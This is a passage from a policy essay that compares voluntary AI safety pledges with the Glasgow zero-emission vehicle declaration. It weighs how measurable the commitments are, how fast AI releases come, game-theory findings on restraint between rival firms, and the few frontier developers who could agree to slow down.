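Perplexity measures capability, so it is closer to a car's engine power than to its exhaust emissions. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in whether they obey instructions. Measuring capability is also becoming more difficult. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has written that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

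Poor measurement makes AI pledges less likely to work than the Glasgow Declaration, because customers, rivals and officials cannot reward or punish what they cannot see. But good measurement did little for Glasgow. Analysts could track Ford's electric share each year, and Ford still retreated without any penalty from the coalition. AI developers can also make promises that outsiders can check, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date. Judged only on whether outsiders can check it, the White House accord is clearer than clause D, whose "leading markets" nobody has defined. The risk is that companies will do what is easy to count and neglect more important commitments.

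### Fourteen years or a few months

Clause D gave carmakers fourteen years. Leading AI developers release important models every few months, and a company that did so every four months would release 42 in that time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now wrote most of the code at the big AI firms. When he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, his first concern was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

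An AI safety pledge written around particular tests or dangers can become outdated before anyone has checked whether companies kept it, whereas a car with no exhaust emissions will still count as zero-emission in 2035. AI companies can also reverse their plans more cheaply than carmakers. Ford had to write off billions of dollars of investment to reverse its plans, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by publishing a new version of a document. The fast pace of change in AI therefore probably makes pledges less likely to work.

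One advantage of fast releases is that they test a promise early. Nobody can know until 2035 whether General Motors will reach its target, but a developer that promises to test every new model has to keep that promise several times a year. Rivals can respond to a breach at the next release, and the executives who signed will probably still be in charge. Such repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier.

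But rivals have to notice a breach before they can respond to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, restraint at moderate levels of danger lasts only if firms deploy models soon after building them, because a long gap lets a cheating firm gain a large lead before the other reacts. If the danger is great enough, restraint can last regardless of the gap. A carmaker could hardly hide a new engine factory for a year, but an AI developer can use a powerful model internally without announcing it.

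Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms hold back more readily when they care more about distant profits. Huamani and Chan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record stock market listings, though OpenAI had postponed its listing until after 2026 while it worked on safety. Shareholders who want fast growth could make both companies less patient.

### A handful of developers

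The clearest advantage of AI pledges is that only a few companies develop frontier AI, whereas the Glasgow organisers had to persuade dozens of governments and a large, scattered industry. Five developers form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while the 21 carmakers in the ICCT's rating form 210. If each company had an independent 10% chance of refusing, there would be a 59% chance that all five developers signed and an 11% chance that all 21 carmakers did.

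A small group can also agree quickly. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The carmakers had negotiated for months before Glasgow, and most of the largest still declined to sign. A pledge with few signatories also covers more of a small industry. In the earlier example, three of ten producers would sign. With the same costs and benefits, three would still sign if there were only five, which raises coverage from 30% to 60%.

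Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than slowing down. Huamani and Chan listed domestic and foreign competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated effort. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace development. The signatories evidently thought a statement by four companies would not be enough.

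The best counter-argument is that concentration makes each refusal more serious. If producers are the same size, one refusal removes about 5% of coverage when there are 21 of them and 20% when there are five. In the weakest-link case, one refusal may remove the whole benefit. A company that knows the others need its signature can also demand weaker terms. The four labs that agreed in September were all American, so their agreement left out every Chinese developer, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments either.

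As methods spread and computing power becomes cheaper, more companies may be able to build models that only a few can build now. A model that is no longer at the frontier can still be dangerous, so a pledge limited to today's leaders would cover less of the risk each year unless newcomers joined. Adding them would bring back the difficulty of persuading many companies at once. A narrow pledge also has a political drawback, since critics already argue that government help for a slowdown could mainly protect the companies that are ahead.
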